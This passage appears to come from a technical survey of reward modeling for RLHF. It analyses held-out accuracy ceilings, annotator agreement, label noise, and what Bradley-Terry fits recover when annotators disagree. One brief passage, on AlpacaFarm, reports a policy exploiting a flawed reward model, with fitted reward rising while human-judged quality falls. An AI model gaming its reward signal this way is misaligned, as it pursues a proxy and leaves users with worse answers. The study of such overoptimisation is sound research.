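When a network can memorize every label, a single pass can leave it far from the maximum-likelihood estimate. Training loss drops further with each new epoch, which shows that one pass stops well short of the minimum. The theorem by Sun and colleagues for networks on frozen embeddings allows a training loss slightly above the minimum, but this gap is too large. The proof for a finite list of candidates requires only that the fitted model make the recorded choices at least as probable as the true reward does. A model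 trained for one pass might meet that condition, but developers cannot check it without knowing the true reward.

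## Why accuracy on unseen comparisons stops at about 65 to 75 percent

Developers can calculate held-out accuracy without knowing the true reward, so they report it more often than any other measure. It has mostly stayed between 65 and 75 percent on human comparisons since 2020, even though base models and datasets have grown much larger. To understand why, we can first compare accuracy with how often people agree with each other on the same kind of data.

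The early figures come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Stanford. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries and also tested them on summaries of news articles. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, which separates the effect of new annotators from that of new comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the HH-RLHF comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Touvron and colleagues later tested the Llama 2 reward models on them. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how well crowdworkers agreed about answers from a seven-billion-parameter model.

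Two newer studies used specialists. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) had 203 travel experts compare itineraries, with three experts judging each of 1,468 pairs. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs.

| Data | Held-out accuracy | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| InstructGPT | 72.4%, or 69.6% for new annotators | 72.6% |
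| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 72.0% (Llama 2) | about 63%, researchers with crowdworkers |
| Meta's helpfulness comparisons | 63.2% (Llama 2) | not given |
| AlpacaFarm | not given | 66%, one person with the majority of three others |
| Travel plans | 60.3%, against majority votes | 71.7% |
| Graphic designs | 61.1% | 74.1%, described as a single-rater ceiling |

The small models in the memorization study peaked at 65 and 72 percent, which is in the same range. The last two rows are lower, but those datasets are tiny and neither consists of chat.

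A reward model can predict people's choices better than people predict each other's. On HH-RLHF, accuracy is well above agreement, although the comparison is rough because the two groups of people in that row differ. So even though accuracy nearly equals agreement in the first two rows, this doesn't show that the reward models have reached a human limit.

### The highest possible accuracy

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would prefer the first response in a pair. The best prediction for a new label is the majority's preference, which is right with probability $q=\max(p,1-p)$. The Bayes accuracy is the average of $q$ over all pairs. No predictor can do better without information about the individual annotator.

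Under the Bradley-Terry model, $q$ is the logistic function of the size of the reward gap. If every test pair had a gap of 1, even the true reward would predict only 73 percent of the held-out labels correctly.

Two annotators who label a pair independently agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is only 61 percent at a gap of 1. A good model matches a new label more often than another person does, because it always picks the majority's choice and a person sometimes doesn't.

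Let $a$ be the average agreement over all pairs. It limits the Bayes accuracy on both sides:

$$a\;\le\;\text{Bayes accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The lower bound holds for each pair separately, because

$$q-\big[q^2+(1-q)^2\big]=(1-q)(2q-1)\ge 0.$$

The upper bound follows because $2a-1$ is the average of $(2q-1)^2$, and the average of a quantity never exceeds the square root of its average square. The average of $2q-1$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{2a-1}$.

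Both ends of the range can occur. Take an agreement rate of $a=0.73$, close to the figure for InstructGPT. If all annotators agree on 46 percent of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the agreement rate is $0.46+0.27=0.73$. The best predictor is also right 73 percent of the time, because it gets all the unanimous pairs and half of the others. If annotators instead split 84 to 16 on every pair, the agreement rate is still about 73 percent, but the best predictor reaches 84 percent.

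Real pairs presumably lie between these extremes. The table's values were calculated assuming normally distributed reward gaps with mean zero, and the last column uses the majority vote of three annotators instead of a single label.

| Standard deviation of the gaps | Agreement | Bayes accuracy, one label | Bayes accuracy, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 67% | 74% |
| 2 | 70% | 78% | 84% |
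| 3 | 77% | 84% | 89% |

An agreement of 73 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 and a Bayes accuracy of about 80 percent. On that assumption, InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4 percent, was about eight points below the best possible accuracy. The agreement rate alone only places the shortfall between almost nothing and 11 points.

Majority votes can raise the ceiling because they remove some of the randomness from the labels. The majority of three votes matches the preferred side of a pair with probability $3q^2-2q^3$, which exceeds $q$ whenever $q$ is strictly between one half and one. The gain again depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. For $a=0.73$, the ceiling stays at 73 percent if every pair is either unanimous or a coin flip, and it rises to 93 percent if all pairs are equally hard. Accuracy on majority labels is therefore not comparable with accuracy on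 single labels, even for the same responses.

These formulas assume that the two annotators judge independently and come from the same population as the people who labeled the test set. They also treat any habit that annotators share as part of the preference.

### Working back from agreement to a ceiling

Dubois and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority of three others, so their figure needs a different conversion. If all pairs are equally hard, a 66 percent match rate implies a Bayes accuracy of $q=0.74$. If the pairs are a mixture of unanimous choices and coin flips, the Bayes accuracy is 66 percent. The ceiling for a reward model trained on such data therefore lies between 66 and 74 percent. Two annotators would agree between 62 and 66 percent of the time, so the published figure slightly overstates agreement if read as the rate for two people.

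Qu and colleagues use the agreement between experts to correct their model's accuracy for noise. They assume that each pair has a hidden correct answer, that every expert gives it with the same probability $r$, and that an expert who doesn't give it picks one of the other options at random. There are three options because experts could also reject both itineraries. Under these assumptions, an agreement of 71.7 percent gives $r=0.84$, and the model's accuracy rises from 60.3 percent to 68.9 percent when measured against the hidden answers.

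This correction is too large. The formula treats 60.3 percent as the model's rate of agreement with one expert, but it is the rate of agreement with majority votes, which contain much less noise. Repeating the calculation with two options and majority labels gives about 62 percent. Most of the model's errors therefore had causes other than label noise.

The check of the assumption is also weaker than it looks, because close agreement with the prediction was almost guaranteed. The formula predicts that all three experts should agree on 59.4 percent of pairs, and the actual share was 59.0 percent. But when three people choose between two options, either all three agree or exactly two do. The share of unanimous votes must then be $(3a-1)/2$, where $a$ is the average rate at which two experts agree. That gives 57.5 percent here, however much the difficulty varies between pairs. The experts also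 had a third option, but this changes the relation only where all three answered differently, which happened on about 3 percent of pairs.

Three votes per pair are not enough to locate the ceiling between the two bounds. Four votes can narrow the range, because the share of two-to-two splits depends on how difficulty is distributed across pairs. These splits are more common when half of all pairs are coin flips and the rest always get unanimous votes than when all pairs are moderately clear.

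Maximum likelihood fits the choice probabilities, so it may not give the highest accuracy when the model is wrong. On the same 13 features, a Bradley-Terry fit reached 58.2 percent accuracy, while a grid search that directly maximized the number of correctly ordered pairs reached 60.3 percent. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95 percent interval for the grid search runs from 53 to 67 percent.

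### Clear preferences and near-ties

Touvron and colleagues asked Meta's annotators to rate how much better the preferred response was, then reported reward-model accuracy for each rating. The results are from 2023, but they isolate the effect of near-ties unusually well because the reward model and the data source stay the same within each column.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
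|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall accuracies are almost equal, but the values in the last column span nearly 40 points. A developer could raise the average by 10 points without improving the model, just by collecting fewer pairs whose responses are similar in quality. Llama 2's average may have been low partly because its data had more of these pairs, since an improving policy tends to produce pairs in which both responses are good.

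Near-ties do not explain all the errors, since the helpfulness model was also wrong on 19 percent of the pairs that annotators considered clearest. If nearly everyone would have made the same choice on those pairs, most of these errors come from the model. But the same person makes the choice and rates how clear it is, so a strongly held but unusual opinion also counts as a clear case. The memorization study found something similar in PRISM, where stronger preferences were hardly easier to predict than weaker ones.

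RewardBench scores look so different because the benchmark consists mainly of clear cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2,985 test pairs. The chat category pairs a good answer with a bad one, and the reasoning category pairs correct mathematics or code with incorrect. The safety category pairs a refusal with a compliant answer to an unsafe request and tests whether the model prefers the right one. A harder chat category pairs a good answer with a great one.

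Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 94.1 percent on RewardBench in October 2024, after training on 6,766 human comparisons. It scored 98.1 percent on reasoning but 85.7 percent on the harder chat pairs, so even within the benchmark, accuracy falls when the two responses are harder to tell apart. The same reward model can score 94 percent on RewardBench and 70 percent on raw human comparisons. The highest achievable accuracy on RewardBench is close to 100 percent because its designers chose pairs with a known answer, but for random pairs of answers to everyday questions it may be 75 or 80 percent.

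High scores on clear pairs still require good training data. Wang and colleagues note that 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer dataset did not exceed 60 percent on the harder chat category, while the same base model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings exceeded 80 percent. Since label noise in the test set was not the obstacle on these pairs, the difference shows that something in the training data, such as the quality of the responses or the care of the annotators, limited the lower-scoring models.

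Cleaning a dataset also changes the ceiling. Wang and colleagues had three to five people label each pair on a scale from much worse to much better. They kept the three most similar ratings, then dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even these were far apart and another 22 percent where the average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement.

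Much of that rise comes from the selection itself. If five people chose at random between "slightly better" and "slightly worse", at least three would always give the same answer, so the three most similar ratings would agree perfectly even though the labels contained no information. The filter probably removes many disputed pairs, but a kappa of 0.878 does not mean that new annotators would agree with the labels that closely.

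### More data and larger models

Accuracy rises only slowly with more data or larger models, which suggests that a shortage of either is not the main cause of the plateau. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the size of the model about 1.8 points. At 1.1 points per doubling, a gain of 10 points would take about 550 times as much data, so their dataset of some 65,000 comparisons would have to grow to about 35 million.

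Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, varied only the number of comparisons, using four public datasets and models of 350 million to seven billion parameters. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave the largest average gains, between 2.4 and 4.7 percent per doubling. On every dataset, the seven-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. One explanation is that larger models have already learned most of what the extra comparisons contain, but the same pattern would appear if their accuracy were near a ceiling.

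Training on more data from the same source often did not improve accuracy on RewardBench and sometimes reduced it. Shen and colleagues report a case in which a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Accuracy on new pairs from the training distribution can therefore improve without improving on other kinds of pairs.

*WorldPM* (2025) ran a larger experiment, training models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums. Its results depended on what the test measured.

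| Kind of test | Effect of scale |
|---|---|
| Detecting deceptive features of a response | steady improvement with more data and larger models |
| Questions with a well-defined answer | improvement that appears only in larger models |
| Subjective preferences of a few people or of an AI | no trend |

This is roughly what we would expect if subjective comparisons were near their ceiling and the other tests were not. Another explanation is that the models learned from forum users, while the subjective tests recorded the tastes of a few other judges. A preference that the two groups do not share would stay hard to predict at any scale. Training on the forum data first did improve results after later training on the target dataset, by more than 5 percent on many of the most important tests, so at least some of the earlier shortfall was not noise.

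### New annotators and shared habits

InstructGPT split its data by annotator to test how well reward models predict the preferences of people who supplied no training labels. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points, from 72.4 to 69.6 percent. New annotators are therefore a minor cause of the plateau when everyone in the pool follows the same instructions. The drop could be larger for users whose preferences differ systematically from those of the pool.

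Habits that annotators share raise accuracy because they make labels easier to predict. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer answers. A reward model that learns this habit matches more held-out labels, and the Bayes accuracy also includes this gain. Picking the best of 16 responses with the fitted reward raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the added text was probably useful, but held-out accuracy does not measure how much.

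Other annotator habits also act as noise. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may be influenced by the response they read last, although stronger language models may also have written more of the second responses. A reward model's input does not include the order of the responses, so it cannot predict choices that depend on that order. The imbalance is too small to explain much of the plateau.

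Shen and colleagues also tested whether similar responses make poor training data. They used text embeddings to measure how similar the two responses in each pair were, then compared models trained only on the less similar pairs with models trained on random samples of the same size. Training on the less similar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion or more parameters. Similar wording in the training pairs is therefore unlikely to limit larger reward models. The experiment does not rule out an effect from responses being similar in quality, which embeddings measure poorly.

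### What happens when labels are flipped

Deliberately flipping labels varies the noise while the prompts, responses and model stay the same. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, a true choice probability $p$ becomes

$$p'=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p'-\tfrac12=(1-2\epsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

Flipping each label with probability $\epsilon$ below one half does not change which option the majority prefers in any pair. With unlimited data, a model that can fit every compared pair therefore still ranks them all correctly. Its reward gaps shrink, however, because all probabilities move towards one half. With 30 percent of labels flipped, a gap of 1 becomes 0.37 and a gap of 3 becomes 0.76. No gap can exceed 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7.

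Flipping labels shrinks large reward gaps by a greater factor than small ones, so it can reverse the order of two responses that annotators never compare directly. Suppose the true rewards are 4 for A, 3.9 for B, 1.9 for D and 0 for C, and annotators compare A with C, B with D, and D with C. When 30 percent of the labels are flipped, A's estimated lead over C is 0.81. B's estimated lead over C is 1.24, the sum of its lead over D (0.63) and D's lead over C (0.61). B therefore ranks above A, and collecting more comparisons of the same pairs does not correct the order.

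Flipping also reduces the information in a finite dataset. If each label is flipped with probability $\epsilon$, the signal in each label for fairly even pairs shrinks by the factor $1-2\epsilon$, while the random variation hardly changes. As a result, $n$ of these comparisons are only about as informative as $(1-2\epsilon)^2 n$ clean ones. If 30 percent of the labels are flipped, the dataset is about as informative as a clean one 16 percent of its size.

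Shen and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels in each dataset and recorded how much of the best evaluation accuracy remained.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

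Their claim that the datasets are extremely robust to noise relies on percentages of the best accuracy, which make the results look better than they are. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, so a model whose best accuracy is 65 percent would keep 77 percent of that accuracy by guessing. The 78.9 percent for Llama 2 on HH-RLHF could therefore mean that the model lost almost all of its advantage over guessing. The values around 95 percent are good results by either measure.

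The losses on PKU-SafeRLHF fit the calculation above. Cutting the data to one sixth reverses about 2.6 doublings, so at 2.4 to 4.7 percent per doubling, the expected loss is 6 to 12 percent. The four models lost 6 to 15 percent of their best accuracy.

The more labels were flipped, the closer the predicted probabilities moved to one half, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30 percent of the labels improved calibration, reducing the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had presumably been overconfident before.

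Dubois and colleagues flipped 25 percent of their simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency. They argue that this noise is unbiased and leaves the underlying preference unchanged. The majority preference in each pair does stay the same, but the flips remove as much information as discarding 7,500 of 10,000 comparisons would.

Their results suggest that the loss matters. In human evaluations against an older OpenAI model, a policy trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43 percent of comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44 percent. A policy trained on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50 percent. The two sets of labels came from different simulated annotators, so flipping may not explain the whole difference.

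These experiments add noise to the training labels, and the high scores are possible only because the evaluation labels are left unchanged. Noise in existing datasets affects both, so the experiments don't show that it is harmless to measured accuracy. If 30 percent of test labels are flipped, a model that picks the right side in 90 percent of pairs matches only 66 percent of the labels.

### Are 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF wrong?

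In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate much higher noise levels for some public datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look inconsistent with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 39 percent of the samples in HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600) and 48 percent in SHP, a dataset based on votes for Reddit comments. The estimates for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF were between 1 and 6 percent.

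We can test the larger figures against the accuracies reward models have reached. If a wrong label is one that contradicts the majority preference for its pair, the share of wrong labels equals one minus the Bayes accuracy. No model's accuracy on fresh labels can exceed the Bayes accuracy, so the share of wrong labels is at most the model's error rate.

Llama 2's helpfulness model matched 72 percent of the labels in the helpful part of HH-RLHF and 71 percent in the harmless part. Apart from sampling error, at most 28 percent of the labels in the helpful part and 29 percent in the harmless part can therefore be wrong. If 39 percent were wrong, no model could exceed 61 percent accuracy. The contradiction is larger for SHP, where the same model reached 80 percent, but 48 percent wrong labels would limit it to 52 percent.

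Part of the discrepancy comes from analyzing individual responses rather than comparisons. Pan and colleagues study models that learn from single responses, and 321,600 is about the number of responses in HH-RLHF, twice the number of comparisons. The program therefore probably checked each response's "preferred" or "rejected" label without considering the other response in the pair. A good response can lose to a better one, and its label then looks inconsistent even though the annotator made no mistake.

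Even with perfect annotators, many labels can't be predicted reliably from one response alone. Suppose the two responses to a prompt are drawn independently from the same distribution of quality and the better one always wins. A response that is better than a share $u$ of possible responses wins with probability $u$, so the best prediction from that response alone is right with probability $\max(u,1-u)$. This averages 75 percent, so a quarter of the labels would contradict the best prediction even though every label is correct.

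This problem does not arise for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain ratings of individual responses that the researchers converted into high and low classes. The estimates for these datasets therefore measure something different from the estimates for the other group.

HH-RLHF may still have noisier labels than other datasets. In the flipping experiments, predictions from models trained on it moved to one half faster than those from models trained on UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the data already contained noise. They also found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback. Near-ties and careless annotators both produce inconsistent labels, and with only one label per pair, we cannot tell which is the cause.

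The limit of 28 percent applies only to labels that contradict the majority. If most annotators prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, their labels are wrong by a factual standard but easy to predict. Such errors raise accuracy, and a program that looks for unpredictable labels would miss them.

### What the accuracy implies about the reward

A model with 72 percent accuracy can misrank far fewer than 28 percent of pairs, because some labels go against the majority's choice. Suppose a label matches the majority's choice with the same probability $q$ for every pair, and the model picks that choice in a share $c$ of pairs. Its accuracy is then $cq+(1-c)(1-q)$. An accuracy of 72 percent means that the model misranks about 2 percent of pairs if $q=0.73$ ($c=0.98$), and about 18 percent if $q=0.84$ ($c=0.82$).

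The distance to the ceiling also contains some information about regret. Misranking a pair with true gap $d$ lowers expected accuracy by $2\sigma(d)-1$, which is never more than $d/2$. Choosing the worse response costs $d$ in reward. Averaging over test pairs gives

$$\text{reward lost per choice}\;\ge\;2\,\big(\text{Bayes accuracy}-\text{accuracy}\big).$$

A model with 72 percent accuracy, where the ceiling is 80 percent, therefore loses at least 0.16 units of reward on average when it chooses between the two responses in a test pair. The bound is close to the true loss when the reward gaps are small, and mistakes on these near-ties reduce accuracy and reward only slightly. The true loss can be much larger than the bound when the model misranks clear pairs.

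This inequality requires the Bradley-Terry model and applies only to pairs like those in the test set, not to the responses that a newly trained policy writes. A reward model that reaches the accuracy ceiling can still get the sizes of the reward gaps wrong.

In *AlpacaFarm*, training a policy with PPO on a reward model fitted to 10,000 human comparisons raised its win rate from 44 to 55 percent, even though annotators agreed with the majority of their colleagues only two thirds of the time. With further optimization, the fitted reward kept rising but the win rate fell. The win rate also fell with noisy simulated annotators, but not with a single consistent GPT-4 annotator. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels degrade the reward model in ways that a policy can exploit. In further tests, the decline was strongest when they combined randomly flipped labels with a varied pool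 of annotators.

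## What is estimated when annotators differ

Most guarantees for maximum likelihood assume that one reward function explains everyone's choices. When annotators want different things, there may be no such function, even if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. As comparisons accumulate, the estimated rewards still converge to the reward function that best fits the pooled choices. This function can rank responses differently from people's average reward, and it depends on which pairs people compared.

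### The closest Bradley-Terry model

For two responses to the same prompt, let $\bar p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first, and let $q$ be the probability that the reward model predicts. As with rankings split into pairs, the expected log loss is the entropy of $\bar p$ plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $q$ from $\bar p$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the whole training objective splits in this way, whatever process produced the comparisons. With unlimited data, the MLE is therefore

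$$r^\dagger=\arg\min_r\;\mathbb E_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over pairs in the proportions in which annotators compared them. If the Bradley-Terry model is true and the class contains the right reward, every term can be zero at once, so the proportions do not affect the minimum. If the model is false, a better fit on one pair costs accuracy on another, and the pairs with the most comparisons get the better fit.

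The Bradley-Terry model holds only if the pooled log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal those of A over C. This can fail even when annotators don't disagree about which response is better. Suppose half of them prefer A to B by a reward gap of 2 and B to C by a reward gap of 2, while the other half are indifferent. The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for each step but only 1.05 for A over C, where the model requires 1.60. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several.

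Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model is exactly right whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reward is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Data from a strong and a weak language model would satisfy this condition if the strong model's response were always labelled as preferred. The reward would then measure how much more likely the strong model is to write a given response than the weak one is, which may not be what people value. The condition typically fails when someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

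To test the convergence result, the researchers simulated choices among 16 items and trained small neural networks on them. They used one set of choice probabilities that followed the Bradley-Terry model and another that violated it but had the same closest Bradley-Terry model.

| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error, model true | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Reward error, model false | 0.25 | 0.07 |
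| Probability error, model true | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Probability error, model false | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The rewards approached the same target in both cases, but the predicted probabilities stayed much further from the truth when the model was false. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it does not show how far real preferences are from the closest model, because the researchers chose the size of the violation.

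"Closest" also depends on how one measures distance. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the scores by a least-squares fit to the pooled log-odds, with equal weight on every pair. Suppose B beats A 55 percent of the time, A beats C 99.95 percent of the time, and B beats C 95 percent of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, maximum likelihood ranks B first, while the least-squares fit ranks A first because A's log-odds against C are so large. The least-squares target does not change with the number of comparisons per pair, but it requires the win probability of every pair, which is feasible for a chatbot leaderboard but not for free text.

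### A divided population

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B by a gap of 2, and 40 percent prefer B to A by a gap of 10. The pooled probability of choosing A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-10)=0.53,$$

so the MLE puts A ahead by 0.11. The average gap is $0.6\times2-0.4\times10=-2.8$, which favours B. More comparisons only make the estimate of 0.11 more precise.

No other estimation method could do better with the same data, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.11 would produce exactly the same choices. The strength of the minority's preference barely affects these choices. Reducing their gap from 10 to 5 would change the pooled probability by less than half a percentage point.

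Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, for any algorithm that receives only pooled choices, there are two annotators whose average rewards differ from its output by an arbitrarily large amount, even with two responses and exact choice probabilities. For example, if A wins 45 percent of the time, both annotators may prefer B by 0.2, or one may prefer A by 2.2 while the other prefers B by 10, or by 100. Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average reward is not identifiable from anonymous comparisons either.

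The average is not necessarily the right target. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 10 means that a person picks B 99.995 percent of the time. That consistency may reflect how much the choice matters to them, or only how easily they can tell the responses apart. Using the average of −2.8 as the target assumes that consistency measures intensity of feeling. Shirali and colleagues defend the average by arguing that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give a well-defined objective, but they describe the choice of weights as a social and political question.

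### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases in which all the preferences were slight. They had strong preferences on both sides in 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

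The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, of which a pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Most of these are matters of taste or interpretation, so Zhang and colleagues reject the usual view of disagreement as noise. The share of divided pairs is weaker evidence against that view than it seems, because four annotators would still split on 59 percent of pairs if they all had the same reward and each chose the better response with probability 0.8. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain by chance. The most direct evidence would be the same person repeatedly making the same kind of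 choice, but labels on separate pairs do not show this.

The study then tested whether a model's reward gaps can be used to identify divided pairs. A model that had learned the pooled probabilities would give these pairs small gaps. The test measured how often a divided pair gets a smaller gap than another pair, which would be 0.5 by chance. Bradley-Terry models trained from an eight-billion-parameter Llama scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so their gaps gave no useful information about disagreement.

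Models trained on every individual label did no better than models trained on majority votes, even though taking the majority deletes the dissenting labels. Training on individual labels lowered confidence on all kinds of pairs without separating the divided ones from the rest. The networks evidently failed to predict from the text which new pairs would divide people. The limit $r^\dagger$ does not explain this failure, since an exact fit would reproduce the pooled share on every pair if it could.

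A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did. A single reward per response can't distinguish annotators who have no preference from annotators who are evenly split, because both can produce a reward gap of zero.

### Borda count

In an election by Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by the same rule. The relevant score is a response's average probability of beating the others:

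$$\mathrm{BC}(y)=\frac1N\sum_{y'}\bar p(y\succ y').$$

The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, that data are unlimited, that every response has its own score, and that a small squared penalty keeps the scores finite.

A result of Procaccia and colleagues makes the reason plain. At the minimum of the penalized loss, each response satisfies

$$\mathrm{BC}(y)=\lambda\,\hat r(y)+\frac1N\sum_{y'}\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big),$$

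where $\lambda$ is proportional to the penalty and a response counts as winning half its comparisons with itself. This is Zermelo's condition that actual wins equal predicted wins, with an extra term for the penalty. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score.

Ranking by average win rate can fail to put first a response that a majority prefers to every alternative. Suppose A beats B 51 percent of the time and C 55 percent of the time, while B beats C 95 percent of the time. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but B has the highest average win rate, so the MLE ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the majority on every pair prefers the response with the higher average reward.

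Borda count can also favour compromises that nobody likes much. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users want long summaries, a third want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. Yet a medium summary beats either alternative 50.3 percent of the time, so the pooled fit narrowly ranks it first.

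A response's score depends on which responses it is compared with, so the ranking can change when the mix of responses in the dataset changes. Shirali and colleagues give the following example with two equally large groups of users.

| Response | Reward for the first group | Reward for the second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the MLE ranks response 2 first. At 4 percent it ranks response 1 first, because response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does (57 percent of the time against 52 percent). Both cases include every pair and unlimited data, so the ranking's sensitivity to sampling frequencies comes from the estimator.

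To see how common the problem is, the researchers estimated the rewards of different groups of Americans from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, the Borda ranking of the possible answers could change under another sampling distribution, and for 136 of these a different answer could come first. In half of the affected cases, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough. For the other 80 percent of questions, the ranking was the same under any sampling distribution that included all the answers. The comparisons were hypothetical, since respondents had only picked an answer, but the opinions came from a real population.

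Procaccia and colleagues show that adding close copies of a response can also shift the fitted rewards substantially. They propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, which makes the estimate provably stable against such copies.

Hidden differences can also come from the criterion used to label the comparisons. HH-RLHF combines comparisons labelled for helpfulness with comparisons labelled for harmlessness, and the reward model's input does not include which criterion was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52 percent of the time, a model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4 percent of the time, and a model trained on both did so 25 percent of the time.

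They also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response. Scoring responses by the lowest percentile of this distribution instead of its mean reduced the share of harmful choices from 32 to 13 percent. Accuracy on the helpfulness labels was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. The experiment shows that pooling labels collected under two instructions weakens the effect of one of them, but it does not test the Borda theorem, because HH-RLHF compares nearly every response only once.

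### Cycles and the pairs people compare

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time. This can happen even when every annotator has a consistent ranking. If three equally large groups rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the winner of each comparison gets two thirds of the votes, and some randomness in the choices lowers that to 60 percent.

No scores can reproduce such a cycle, because the three reward gaps around it must sum to zero, but the log-odds sum to 1.22. The fitted order depends entirely on which pairs people compare.

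| Pairs compared, equally often | Fitted order | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 0.81 |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 0.81 |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | 0.81 |
| All three | all equal | 0 |

In each of the first three rows, the model fits its data perfectly but gives the last-ranked response a 31 percent chance of beating the first-ranked one, when the true figure is 60 percent. This kind of error can remain even when the data include all three pairs. If only 10 percent of the comparisons are between C and A, and the other two pairs share the rest equally, A still ranks first and leads C by 0.43.

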